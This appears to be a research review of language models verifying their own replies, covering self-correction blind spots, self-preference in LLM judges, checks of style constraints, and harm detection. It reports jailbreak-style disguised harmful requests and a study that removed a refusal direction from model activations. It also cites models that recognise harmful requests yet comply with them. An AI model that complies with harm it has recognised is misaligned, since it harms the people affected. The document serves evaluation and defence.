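Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer despite the error. A model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own answers would have a blind spot of 65%, because 28% is 65% lower than 80%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that had not been trained for long reasoning, on problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average.

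Tsui traces the effect to training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning sets examined, at least half of the examples contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might begin a correction. In two sets of reasoning examples, the median numbers of such words per example were 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui also found that the internal activity of two small models differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's turn or the model's own. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's turn made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it seems to work differently.

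The 64.5% does not measure how models answer when someone asks them to check. A model is expected to reply to a false claim in a user's message, but it can end its turn after stating an answer of its own. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. The effect was also much smaller for mistakes that models had made naturally. When Tsui showed models errors that they had left uncorrected in their own outputs, they caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to correct the rest.

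Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, attempt a formal explanation. They treat the model's internal state as a vector that changes with each token (a word or part of a word). For each step, a matrix describes how a small change in one state alters the next, and the product of these matrices describes how an error spreads through the text. The size of the product's largest eigenvalue, ρ, determines whether errors eventually fade (ρ below 1) or persist and grow. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction when its relative effect on the state, κ, satisfies

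κ > (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

The right-hand side is zero when ρ = 1 and negative above that, so any word should remove the blind spot wherever the theory predicts one. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous there. They explain the success of "Wait" with ρ = 0.95, a value at which the theory predicts no blind spot. The proof also assumes that an error in a user's message does not spread the way the model's own error does. But Tsui planted identical words in both places, so a theory has to explain why the place matters. The account based on training data has much better support.

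### When a model prefers its own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text over someone else's, so it involves different outputs, whereas self-attribution bias and the blind spot concern a single output presented in different ways. Self-preference would matter for the pharmacy if the chatbot had to choose between its own draft and a pharmacist's edit, but it matters less when the chatbot chooses among several of its own drafts.

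Researchers have proposed two main causes of self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that it increases with a model's ability to recognise its own text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) instead point to familiarity. They argue that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text close to what the judge would have predicted, and that a model's own text usually has low perplexity. Recognition can't fully explain the bias, because, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes, judges also favour models that behave like them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores response style and training data as ways to reduce the bias on open-ended tasks.

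A strong model may also prefer its own answer simply because that answer is better. Chen and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers. When exactly one of two answers to a mathematics problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models were generally wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to favour their own answer.

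Even the 86% does not establish favouritism, because a model that believes a wrong answer will choose it no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the competing answer unchanged. They counted only the extra probability the judge gave its own answer as self-preference. This control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The findings were similar when both models gave the same wrong answer.

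Some self-preference remained. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers with a probability of 62%, 19 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. That estimate comes from only 50 questions, but several other large models showed a similar excess. With the control in place, reasoning before the verdict no longer helped consistently, and Qwen models often became more biased. The improvement that Chen and colleagues saw may therefore have come mostly from the models solving the problem better.

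Chae and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about matters of taste. Before they added labels, seven of their ten judges gave higher average marks to the story ingredients they had chosen themselves. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its choices highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and each judge's strictness, and set aside two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, the remaining difference was 0.003 points. This counts against the familiarity explanation, since each model had recognisable preferences and its own sets should have seemed familiar. But the models chose from ready-made sentences, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of familiar wording. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference in ordinary text was related to self-recognition and length, and much less to perplexity.

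### A set-up to start from

The evidence favours running the check in a new conversation. The user's message should contain the customer's question, any documents or tool records the reply relied on, and the reply itself. It should leave out the reasoning that led to the reply and any mention of who wrote it. The developers should ask for verdicts on a short list of specific requirements, all in one request and each phrased as something the reply should do. Having the model reason through the check is worth the extra computation when a requirement calls for calculation or a comparison with a document.

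Developers should choose the wording and the threshold by testing this exact format on recent replies from the deployed model. A follow-up question in the original conversation often takes less computation, because the model can reuse work it has already done. Before choosing it for that reason, developers should measure how much it reduces recall.

Checking an answer in a new conversation does not make up for missing knowledge. The verifiers that misjudged answers about medical scans were already working in a fresh context. A chatbot that never learned the warning about warfarin will probably approve the reply whatever the format of the check, unless a document or a rubric item supplies the warning.

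A verifier might also treat a reply as its own because of the reply's style, even when the author isn't named. Chae and colleagues did not test whether a model's recognisable style has the same effect as an explicit label. Long agent tasks, which Khullar and colleagues did not study, are harder still, because developers can't always remove the original context without removing evidence. For example, only a record of the chatbot's actions can confirm its claim to have checked the prescribing information.

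## Tone, style and format

Tone and format should be easier for a model to check alone than other norms, because the whole reply is available to check, but this is true only to a point. Models miscount words, and the text doesn't show how a reader will react to it.

The norm covers three kinds of requirement, each with its own ground truth. For countable constraints, such as a set length, banned words or a fixed layout, the ground truth is the result of a program that applies a stated counting rule. For perceived qualities, such as warmth, formality and clarity, it is how a sample of the intended readers rates the reply. Fit to an audience or culture depends on what a particular group expects, so members of that group have to judge both whether an expectation applies to the situation and whether the reply meets it.

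### Countable constraints

Even a word count needs a rule for what counts as a word. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted everything between spaces as a word, including formatting marks, so a heading typed as "## Dosage" would count as two words. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) strips out bold, italic and heading marks before its programs check a reply. A reply near a word limit could pass under one rule and fail under the other.

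Models often break countable constraints. Zhan and colleagues asked eleven models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models hit the target 49.5% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words", but only 28.9% when told to avoid any number of words other than N. A positive sentence that put the number at the end did almost as badly, so the negative wording wasn't the whole problem.

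Models also miscount when they judge. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), five judges rated the length of the same text and reported counts from 79 to about 120 words. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the lowest count and marked the text down as too short, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave the highest and found the length comparable to that of the reference texts. If the limit were "under 120 words", the text would fail by Claude's count and easily pass by Gemini's.

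In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small open models estimate the length of their own summaries. The estimates were accurate for short texts, but the errors grew with length. When a program inserted a running word count after each sentence, the share of Qwen3-8B's summaries that came within ten words of the target rose from 6% to 47.5%, with almost no change in rated quality.

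Larger models also miss broken requirements when they judge several at once. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge 820 pieces of writing, each of which had to meet several requirements, such as a word count, a keyword and a positive tone. When GPT-4.1 gave a single overall verdict, it caught only 19% of the 429 pieces that broke a requirement. When it listed the requirements, judged each one separately and combined the verdicts with a logic program, it caught 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 13%. When it also wrote short programs to check the countable requirements and judged only the rest itself, it caught 95%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

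Most of the gain in recall came from separating the requirements, and the rest came from checking with code. In all 23 remaining misses, GPT-4.1 altered the text while passing it to the program, and the altered version met the requirements. The program should therefore read the reply directly. A weak model can also choose poorly what to check with code. GPT-4o-mini did worse with this method than with a single verdict, partly because it tried to check topics by searching for a keyword such as "education". Developers can avoid both problems by writing the word counter themselves.

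The case for dividing the work between code and a model extends beyond counting. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) had verifiers choose which of two answers followed an instruction better. When the worse answer broke a length, format or keyword requirement, generated code chose correctly 60.6% of the time and the reasoning model QwQ-32B did so 31.5% of the time. When it broke a style or content requirement, the rates were 13.2% for code and 48.1% for the model. Three of these rates are below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because a verifier got no credit for rating both answers the same. The 48.1% is weak support for the paper's conclusion that advanced models can reliably check style and content requirements.

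Success on common constraints may also not carry over to unusual ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and Graf, 2025) found that most models had overfitted to the few kinds of constraint in popular benchmarks and generalised poorly to 58 new ones. A developer with an unusual layout rule needs to test that rule specifically.

### Self-Refine and the question of taste

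The best-known early evidence that models can improve their own style came from Self-Refine. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues tried it on seven tasks. With GPT-4 drafting, commenting and redrafting, the results were:

| Task | First draft | After refinement | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in a dialogue | 25.4% | 74.6% | Comparisons won |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 3.8% | 36.2% | Comparisons won |
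| Inventing acronyms | 30.4% | 56.0% | Comparisons won |
| Making code readable | 27.4% | 56.2% | Well-named variables |
| Using all of a list of concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% | Concepts covered |
| Making code faster | 27.3% | 36.0% | Programs improved |
| School mathematics | 92.9% | 93.1% | Problems solved |

In mathematics, the models mostly failed to notice that their solutions were wrong. GPT-4 had little room to improve, but GPT-3.5 started at 64.1%, so it had room to improve and didn't improve at all.

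The gains in dialogue and style are harder to interpret because GPT-4 also judged those comparisons. A model that comments on a draft, rewrites it to suit the comment and then picks the better version may favour the rewrite because it matches the model's own preferences. In blind comparisons of dialogue replies, human judges also preferred the refined version, choosing it about 48% of the time and the first draft about 20%, with no preference in the rest. But those judges were the researchers, and the comparisons can't show how much of GPT-4's larger margin came from its own preferences.

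Later work shows that many models share preferences that people hold less strongly. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges preferred the formatted version 73–97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time, close to the average of 57% for two human annotators. The human sample is small, but the gap is wide for most of the judges.

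Judges' preferences on length vary more. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length without adding substance, then scored each judge by the share of its verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) favoured the padded version, GPT-4o (−0.04) was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) leaned towards the shorter one. When the shorter answer was incomplete because it had been cut off, all five judges usually chose the full one.

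People also prefer longer answers, so this preference isn't always a fault in a model judge. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compared judges of spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of 17.3% in models and 12.9% in people. A developer who cares about human readers would be misled only by the difference. These studies mostly had models judge text that others wrote, so the preferences they found are separate from self-preference, and a judge from another developer could easily share them.

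Adding headings to a pharmacy's reply may raise its score without making it seem clearer to customers. Developers can test for this by having the verifier rate the same reply with and without formatting.

### Repeatable verdicts and right ones

A judge's marks can be reliable without being valid. They are reliable if they are repeatable and distinguish between texts with little random error. They are valid if they track the quality they are supposed to measure, which for tone means agreeing with readers. For example, a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is reliable but not valid.

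Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured both for seven judges. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where researchers use it to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here, each text has an underlying quality, θ, and each version of the judging prompt has its own thresholds for awarding marks. The chance that a text receives a mark of at least k is

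P(mark ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

β_k is the quality at which that chance reaches 50%, and α is how sharply the prompt separates texts just below the threshold from those just above it. Choi and colleagues gave each judge the original prompt and three trivially edited versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then calculated

reliability = V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of the estimated qualities across texts and E is the average uncertainty about each estimate. A reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, means that 70% of the variation reflects differences between texts and 30% is measurement error.

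| Texts | Quality | Reliability across the seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Relevance | 0.83–0.93 |
| | Fluency | 0.81–0.92 |
| | Coherence | 0.84–0.94 |
| | Consistency with the source | 0.55–0.91 |
| Dialogue | Naturalness | 0.57–0.87 |
| | Coherence | 0.79–0.86 |
| | Engagingness | 0.70–0.87 |
| | Groundedness | 0.70–0.73 |
| | Understandability | 0.34–0.53 |
| Assistants' replies | Helpfulness | 0.64–0.86 |
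| | Correctness | 0.54–0.76 |
| | Coherence | 0.40–0.68 |
| | Complexity | 0.77–0.89 |
| | Verbosity | 0.74–0.87 |

Judges were reliable on the style of summaries. The only exception among the summary qualities was consistency with the source, which is a matter of accuracy, and four of the seven judges scored below 0.7 on it. On naturalness in dialogue, GPT-4o scored 0.57 and the other six judges scored 0.71 or more. Reliability on a given quality can depend on the type of text. Every judge was reliable on coherence in summaries and dialogue but unreliable on it in assistants' replies.

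Understandability did worst, perhaps partly because judges could answer only yes or no, which made it hard to distinguish between clear replies. Groundedness did better on the same kind of scale, so the scale can't fully explain the result. But when Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, reliability rose to 0.90–0.95. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further. More detailed instructions made marks less sensitive to trivial edits of the prompt, but did little to improve reliability.

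Validity was lower, with judges' marks correlating with human ratings at only about 0.2 to 0.5 across the text tasks. Human raters disagree with one another, so even a perfect judge would not reach a correlation of 1. Still, getting the same answer from a check twice is little evidence that customers would agree with it.

### Models that describe themselves as brief

Developers could also ask a model how it tends to write, which would take less work than checking each reply. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether such answers are informative. Each of 25 models answered 300 questions about its own habits 30 times. The models then wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three LLM judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample.

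The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their writing. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though with only 25 models the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that described themselves as wordy didn't write noticeably more words (a correlation of 0.12), but they were somewhat more likely to offer unrequested further help.

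The questionnaire had no scale for warmth. The closest scale was responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Scores on that scale had a correlation of 0.18 with people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Judging actual replies worked much better. When LLM judges rated replies from other developers' models, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings. The verifier should therefore read the reply and answer questions about it, not about how the model usually writes.

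Contreras also found a possible sign that models and LLM judges share tastes. On responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, and the link with the judges remained after adjusting for length and formatting. A developer who checked self-descriptions against LLM judges might therefore conclude that both were right when neither matched readers' ratings well. However, the difference was only just significant, and a sample of 25 models can't rule out a simpler explanation. Length had a clearer effect on verbosity ratings, which correlated with word count at 0.87 for LLM judges and 0.44 for people, so people seem to judge wordiness by more than word count.

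### Fitting an audience or culture

A reply can break a cultural norm only if the norm applies. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) showed in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* how easily a single question mixes up whether a norm applies with whether it was broken. They audited NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model has to say whether a character's behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. "Neither" is correct when the benchmark pairs the story with a rule from another culture that doesn't apply, but the question doesn't include this definition.

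Singh and colleagues asked seven models separately whether a norm applied and whether the behaviour followed it, and scored the answers with Youden's index, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the prompt gave the specific rule, models averaged 0.63 on the first question and 0.88 on the second. When the prompt gave only a country, they averaged 0.05 and 0.53, and even the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored only 0.15 on the first question.

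When the prompt gives only a country, it omits the rule whose relevance the model is meant to judge, and in the inapplicable cases the country was incidental. The drop to 0.05 therefore doesn't show that models know nothing about other cultures. A developer who asks "Is this reply appropriate for customers in Japan?" creates a similar problem, because the verifier has to guess which expectations the developer means.

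Five small open models confused whether a rule applied with whether it was followed, even when they could see the rule. They were 38 percentage points more likely to call an applicable rule inapplicable if the character had broken it. The two commercial models showed no significant confusion of this kind when the prompt gave the rule. So a strong verifier can answer both questions if the developer asks them separately and supplies the rule.

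Another model can sometimes supply the relevant norms. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to list the norms that applied to a request, then gave the list to a smaller model that wrote the reply. On one benchmark of cultural questions, this raised the share of replies that reflected at least one reference norm from 52.4% to 76.8%. The same 9-billion-parameter model without this training raised it to 72.7%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the training. When the smaller model reasoned first without being given a list, the share rose to only 57.6%.

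An LLM judge produced those scores, so Zhang and colleagues also had two people assess 200 replies. The two people and the judge ranked the four methods in the same order, but their scores sometimes differed. For replies from a version of the small model with extra training, the judge found a reference norm in 64% and the people found one in 55%. In this sample, both gave higher scores to an untrained norm-writer given three worked examples than to the trained one. None of these scores measures how the replies would strike people in the culture concerned. A developer needs readers from that culture to find out, at least to review the written norms.

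### A reply under 120 words, formal and not curt

Suppose a pharmacy requires its chatbot's replies to be "under 120 words, formal, not curt". A customer on warfarin asks whether they can take ibuprofen, and the chatbot replies, "No. Ibuprofen and warfarin don't mix. Ask a pharmacist about paracetamol." This is much safer than answering "yes", but the style of the reply still needs checking.

Code should check the length. A program that splits the reply at spaces counts 11 words, and it passes any reply of up to 119 words. The developers should decide beforehand whether headings and formatting marks count toward the length.

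Checking formality takes both code and a model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) divides the work in a helpful way, by prompting the model to write a program only if the program would check the requirement exactly. A program can check exactly whether a reply contains any contraction on a banned list, such as "don't". The model should judge overall formality, because a reply without contractions can still be full of slang.

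No program can check directly whether a reply is curt. The developers could ask the verifier to rate, on a five-point scale, how well the reply acknowledges the customer's concern and explains what to do next. These criteria are more specific than warmth, which could reward sycophancy. The developers then need a few dozen customers to rate recent replies on the same scale, so they can set the threshold where customers start to find replies curt. The sample should include short replies that customers liked. Otherwise, a verifier that just gives longer replies higher ratings could appear to measure courtesy.

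The reply should pass only if it meets all three requirements. Peng and colleagues average the results from code and from a model during training, which gives the model being trained partial credit. In a filter, an average could let through a gracious reply of 150 words. Because making a reply less curt usually makes it longer, the program should recount the words after every redraft.

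## Harm avoidance

Some replies, such as instructions for a burglary, are harmful whoever asks for them, while the harm in others depends on the reader. For example, "400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day is fine" is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone taking warfarin. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sorts harmful replies into twelve categories, including violent crime, hate speech, breaches of privacy and unqualified advice in fields such as medicine. The ground truth usually comes from people who judge replies using definitions like these.

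Models are fairly good at recognising obvious harm when asked directly. However, much of the evidence concerns harmful requests, and results on models' own replies are weaker.

### Constitutional AI

Before Constitutional AI, developers who wanted a harmless assistant typically paid people to compare tens of thousands of replies. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harm with sixteen written principles. They started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful, and the first stage went as follows:

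1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content. When a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app (which it had made up).
2. A fixed instruction tells the model to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal. The model wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
3. Another instruction tells the model to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new version advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble.
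4. The model repeats the critique and revision, for four rounds in all, each with a principle drawn at random.
5. The researchers fine-tune a fresh model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful replies so that it stays useful.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept scoring higher on a preference model, which predicts which reply people would choose, but high scores are less reliable.

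Bai and colleagues found that having a model write a critique before revising its response made the revisions less harmful in small models but made little difference in large ones. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but a developer who relied on them to learn what was wrong with a response would often be misled.

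In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model chose the less harmful one according to one of the principles. The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model gave each choice, so that weak preferences counted for less than strong ones. They trained a preference model on these probabilities and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it was nearly always close to certain, and the fine-tuned model learned to give extreme replies, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which worked better.

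Human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The raters had been told to prefer engaged replies to evasive ones when both were equally harmless, which favoured the new assistant. The feedback model was also usually separate from the assistant, so the second stage was not strictly a self-check.

This work is now mainly of historical interest because its starting model had no training against harm, whereas current assistants refuse most openly harmful requests. Later researchers have tested self-critique on small open models, used a model's own verdicts directly as a reward, and trained separate guard models to classify inputs or outputs.

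### Self-critique in small models

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) suppressed refusals in four open models by removing one direction from the models' internal activity, to isolate the effect of the critique. They then had the models answer 90 harmful prompts, critique their answers and revise them.

| Model | Effect of self-critique | Usual reason for failure |
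|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Largest reduction, with no harmful replies left in several categories | Missed the harm, or kept it and added a warning |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large reduction | Kept the harm and added a warning |
| Gemma 2 9B | Limited reduction | Missed the harm |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Limited reduction | Missed the harm |

Some critiques even suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. The DeepSeek model, a version of Llama trained to reason, reduced harm more consistently than Llama 3.1, so reasoning may have helped.

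The weak results for Qwen and Gemma may be due more to the removal of refusals than to the models themselves. Removing refusals lowered Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while Llama's score fell by less than one point. Afterwards, Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong, but it still scored 82% on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities. Its knowledge of harm had largely survived, but whether it used that knowledge depended on the form of the question. Developers who want a small model to check itself should therefore test prompts that offer a choice between stated options as well as open requests for a critique.

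### Recognising harm and still producing it

A model can classify a request as harmful and then comply with it. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with 500 harmful requests disguised to get past models' safety training. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, responded to each request and separately classified it as harmful or not. Almost all recognised many more harmful requests than they resisted. Qwen2.5-72B classified all 500 as harmful but resisted only 21% of them.

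Every request was harmful, so the 100% figure doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag harmless requests. The models also judged requests rather than their own replies, so the result doesn't show that they would catch harm in their own answers. A developer could still use these verdicts to stop a request before the model answers it.

Ding and colleagues then trained two smaller models to act on what they recognised. During training, each model judged both the request and its own reply, and the pair of verdicts set a basic reward:

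| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | +1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 |

The model also judged whether the reply suited the request. If a safe reply was unsuitable, its reward changed sign, so refusing a harmless question could earn −0.5 instead of +0.5. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

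After three rounds of 2,000 prompts each, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 81% to 0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B. A GPT model scored the attacks, not the trained models themselves. Qwen's rate fell from 51% to 3% on a separate set of harmful requests that included two kinds of attack absent from training.

The training also seems to have linked how the model classifies requests to how it answers them. When the researchers gave the trained Qwen model further practice at classifying harmful requests, its rate on that separate set fell to 0%. The same practice lowered the original model's rate only from 51% to 46%.

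The verdicts were good enough to be useful in training, but that doesn't show what share of harmful replies they would catch as a filter. Training averages over thousands of replies, so it can tolerate errors that would matter when checking a single reply.

### Models as their own guards

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) had models judge finished replies, including their own. Three Arabic language models each generated 480 replies to harmful prompts. Two human experts labelled every reply, and a third person settled disagreements. Each model then sorted all 1,440 replies into refusals, safe answers, controversial answers and unsafe answers. The table shows how often the models matched the human labels.

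| Judge | Own replies | Other two models' replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 57% | 48% | 51% |
| Fanar 2 | 38% | 51% | 47% |
| Karnak 1 | 58% | 60% | 59% |

None of the three models reliably judged whether replies were safe. They were not consistently less accurate when judging their own replies, but the results don't rule out leniency toward those replies, because the three sets of replies differed. Overall accuracy on four labels doesn't show how many unsafe replies each model missed.

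Abdelnasser and colleagues tested guard models on the same replies, but with only two labels, safe and unsafe. This task is easier, so the accuracy figures are not directly comparable with those above. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Guard | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 85% | 89% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 23% | 4% |
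| PolyGuard | 59% | 7% | 3% |
| Majority vote of the three | 68% | 29% | 3% |

PolyGuard was barely more accurate than calling every reply safe, which would have been right 58% of the time. The majority vote did much worse than Qwen3Guard alone because the two lenient guards could outvote it. Qwen3Guard's recall may be somewhat overstated, because about half of the sample were replies that at least one guard had flagged, and Qwen3Guard flagged far more replies than the others.

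A separate guard is therefore not necessarily better than a self-check, and developers should measure recall in the languages their customers use. When the researchers gave Qwen 3.8 27B the same harmful prompts in six varieties of Arabic, Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% of its replies to prompts in standard Arabic and 2.5–3.6% of its replies to those in regional varieties. The researchers did little testing of the guards on regional varieties, since more than 98% of the labelled replies were in standard Arabic.

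### The dispute over moral self-correction

Moral self-correction is a model's ability to produce less biased or toxic text when a prompt tells it to. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. One set of questions invited stereotyped answers. For example, one story described a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab, and the model was asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The story didn't include that information, so the right answer was that it couldn't be determined.

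Asking models to avoid bias and stereotypes began to work at about 22 billion parameters. When the largest model also reasoned about how to follow the request, its bias score fell by 84%. A second test measured the correlation between a model's choice of pronouns and the actual share of women in each occupation. The largest models could remove this correlation or make it almost perfect, depending on the instruction.

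In a third test, the models decided whether to admit students to a law course who differed only by race. Without the instruction against bias, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white students. With the instruction and reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit them. Such an instruction can therefore make a model overcorrect, and the model does not flag the overcorrection.

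In these experiments, the models received the instruction before answering, so they never reviewed a finished reply. Later studies also contradicted the size threshold, finding similar improvements in models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers still disagree about why the improvement occurs and whether it requires the model to recognise what was wrong.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, argue that self-correction improves a model's answers only superficially. They instructed Mistral 7B over several rounds to avoid bias or toxicity, and its answers improved. They then measured how closely its internal activity matched patterns associated with toxic or biased text. On the toxicity task, the match in the later layers was about 1.03 at worst and 0.98 at best, on a scale from 0 to 2. They concluded that the instruction helps the model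 find a shortcut to acceptable words without removing much of the immoral content from its internal representations.

A small internal change can still have a large effect, however. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared two directions in the internal activity of six small models:

revision shift = average activity for the revised reply − average activity for the first reply

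steering vector = average activity for non-toxic text − average activity for toxic text

The revision shift and the steering vector were much more alike in direction than chance would explain, even when the steering vector came from unrelated text. In all six models, adding the revision shift to the model's activity without any instruction to revise reduced toxicity more than the instruction did. That comparison used the best layer and strength for each model, so it shows the shift's effect under favourable conditions, but it is still good evidence that the shift causes the change in behaviour.

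The same process can make replies more toxic as well as less. On prompts that invited toxic text, one round of instructions to be non-toxic lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average toxicity score from 0.57 to 0.19. On harmless prompts, one round of instructions to be toxic raised it from 0.02 to 0.78. The model seems to be following the instruction more than judging its previous reply.

The score can also miss harm. In one example from Lee and colleagues, revising a sentence about punching someone in the temples lowered its score from 0.975 to 0.001, although the new version still described the punch.

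Repeatedly telling a model to correct itself eventually stops changing the result. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that performance on multiple-choice questions about bias settled after the first round, while removing toxicity from text took up to about six rounds on average. They suggest that the instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, which reduces its uncertainty and makes its wording more stable. But their measure of the model's internal state also settled when they gave only immoral instructions, so a developer shouldn't assume a reply is safe because the model has stopped changing it.

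*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing a self-check. Three small models had to choose the less toxic of two replies from their own series of revisions. Their revisions reduced toxicity more often than the models correctly identified the less toxic reply. For four of six kinds of bias, Mistral 7B also became worse at identifying the stereotyped group in a question when the prompt included material from its self-correction.

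The comparison on toxicity is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers drew the two replies at random from the series, and neighbouring revisions can be nearly identical. By contrast, they measured the reduction in toxicity between the first and last replies. Even so, the result fits the earlier evidence that models can correct errors they don't detect. Feedback from a larger model worked better than the general instruction on all twelve benchmark tasks. On the toxicity task, it lowered Mistral's average score from 0.053 to 0.022, while the instruction alone lowered it to 0.043.

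These findings are compatible because an instruction can push a model towards less toxic text without the model identifying what was wrong. Developers can use such an instruction to reduce harm, but not to decide whether to block a reply.

### Harm that the reply does not show

Tests of toxicity and dangerous instructions mostly cover harm that is visible in the text. It is harder to check a reply that is dangerous only to some people, such as a model's advice to a pharmacy customer who takes warfarin. If the customer mentions warfarin, a verifier that knows about the interaction has the information to catch the danger, but otherwise it can't find the danger by examining the reply further.

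Benchmarks can leave out this kind of harm because it is difficult to score. Abdelnasser and colleagues excluded specialised advice, the MLCommons category that covers medicine, law and finance. A disclaimer alone can make advice in that category count as safe, and they judged that current guard models couldn't assess disclaimers reliably. High recall on the remaining categories is therefore weak evidence of how a guard would treat advice on ibuprofen.

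Developers can turn part of the problem into a requirement that a verifier can check from the text. For example, a pharmacist could add the requirement "The reply asks about other medicines before recommending a dose." The verifier can check this without a list of the customer's medicines, although it still can't check whether the customer answers truthfully.

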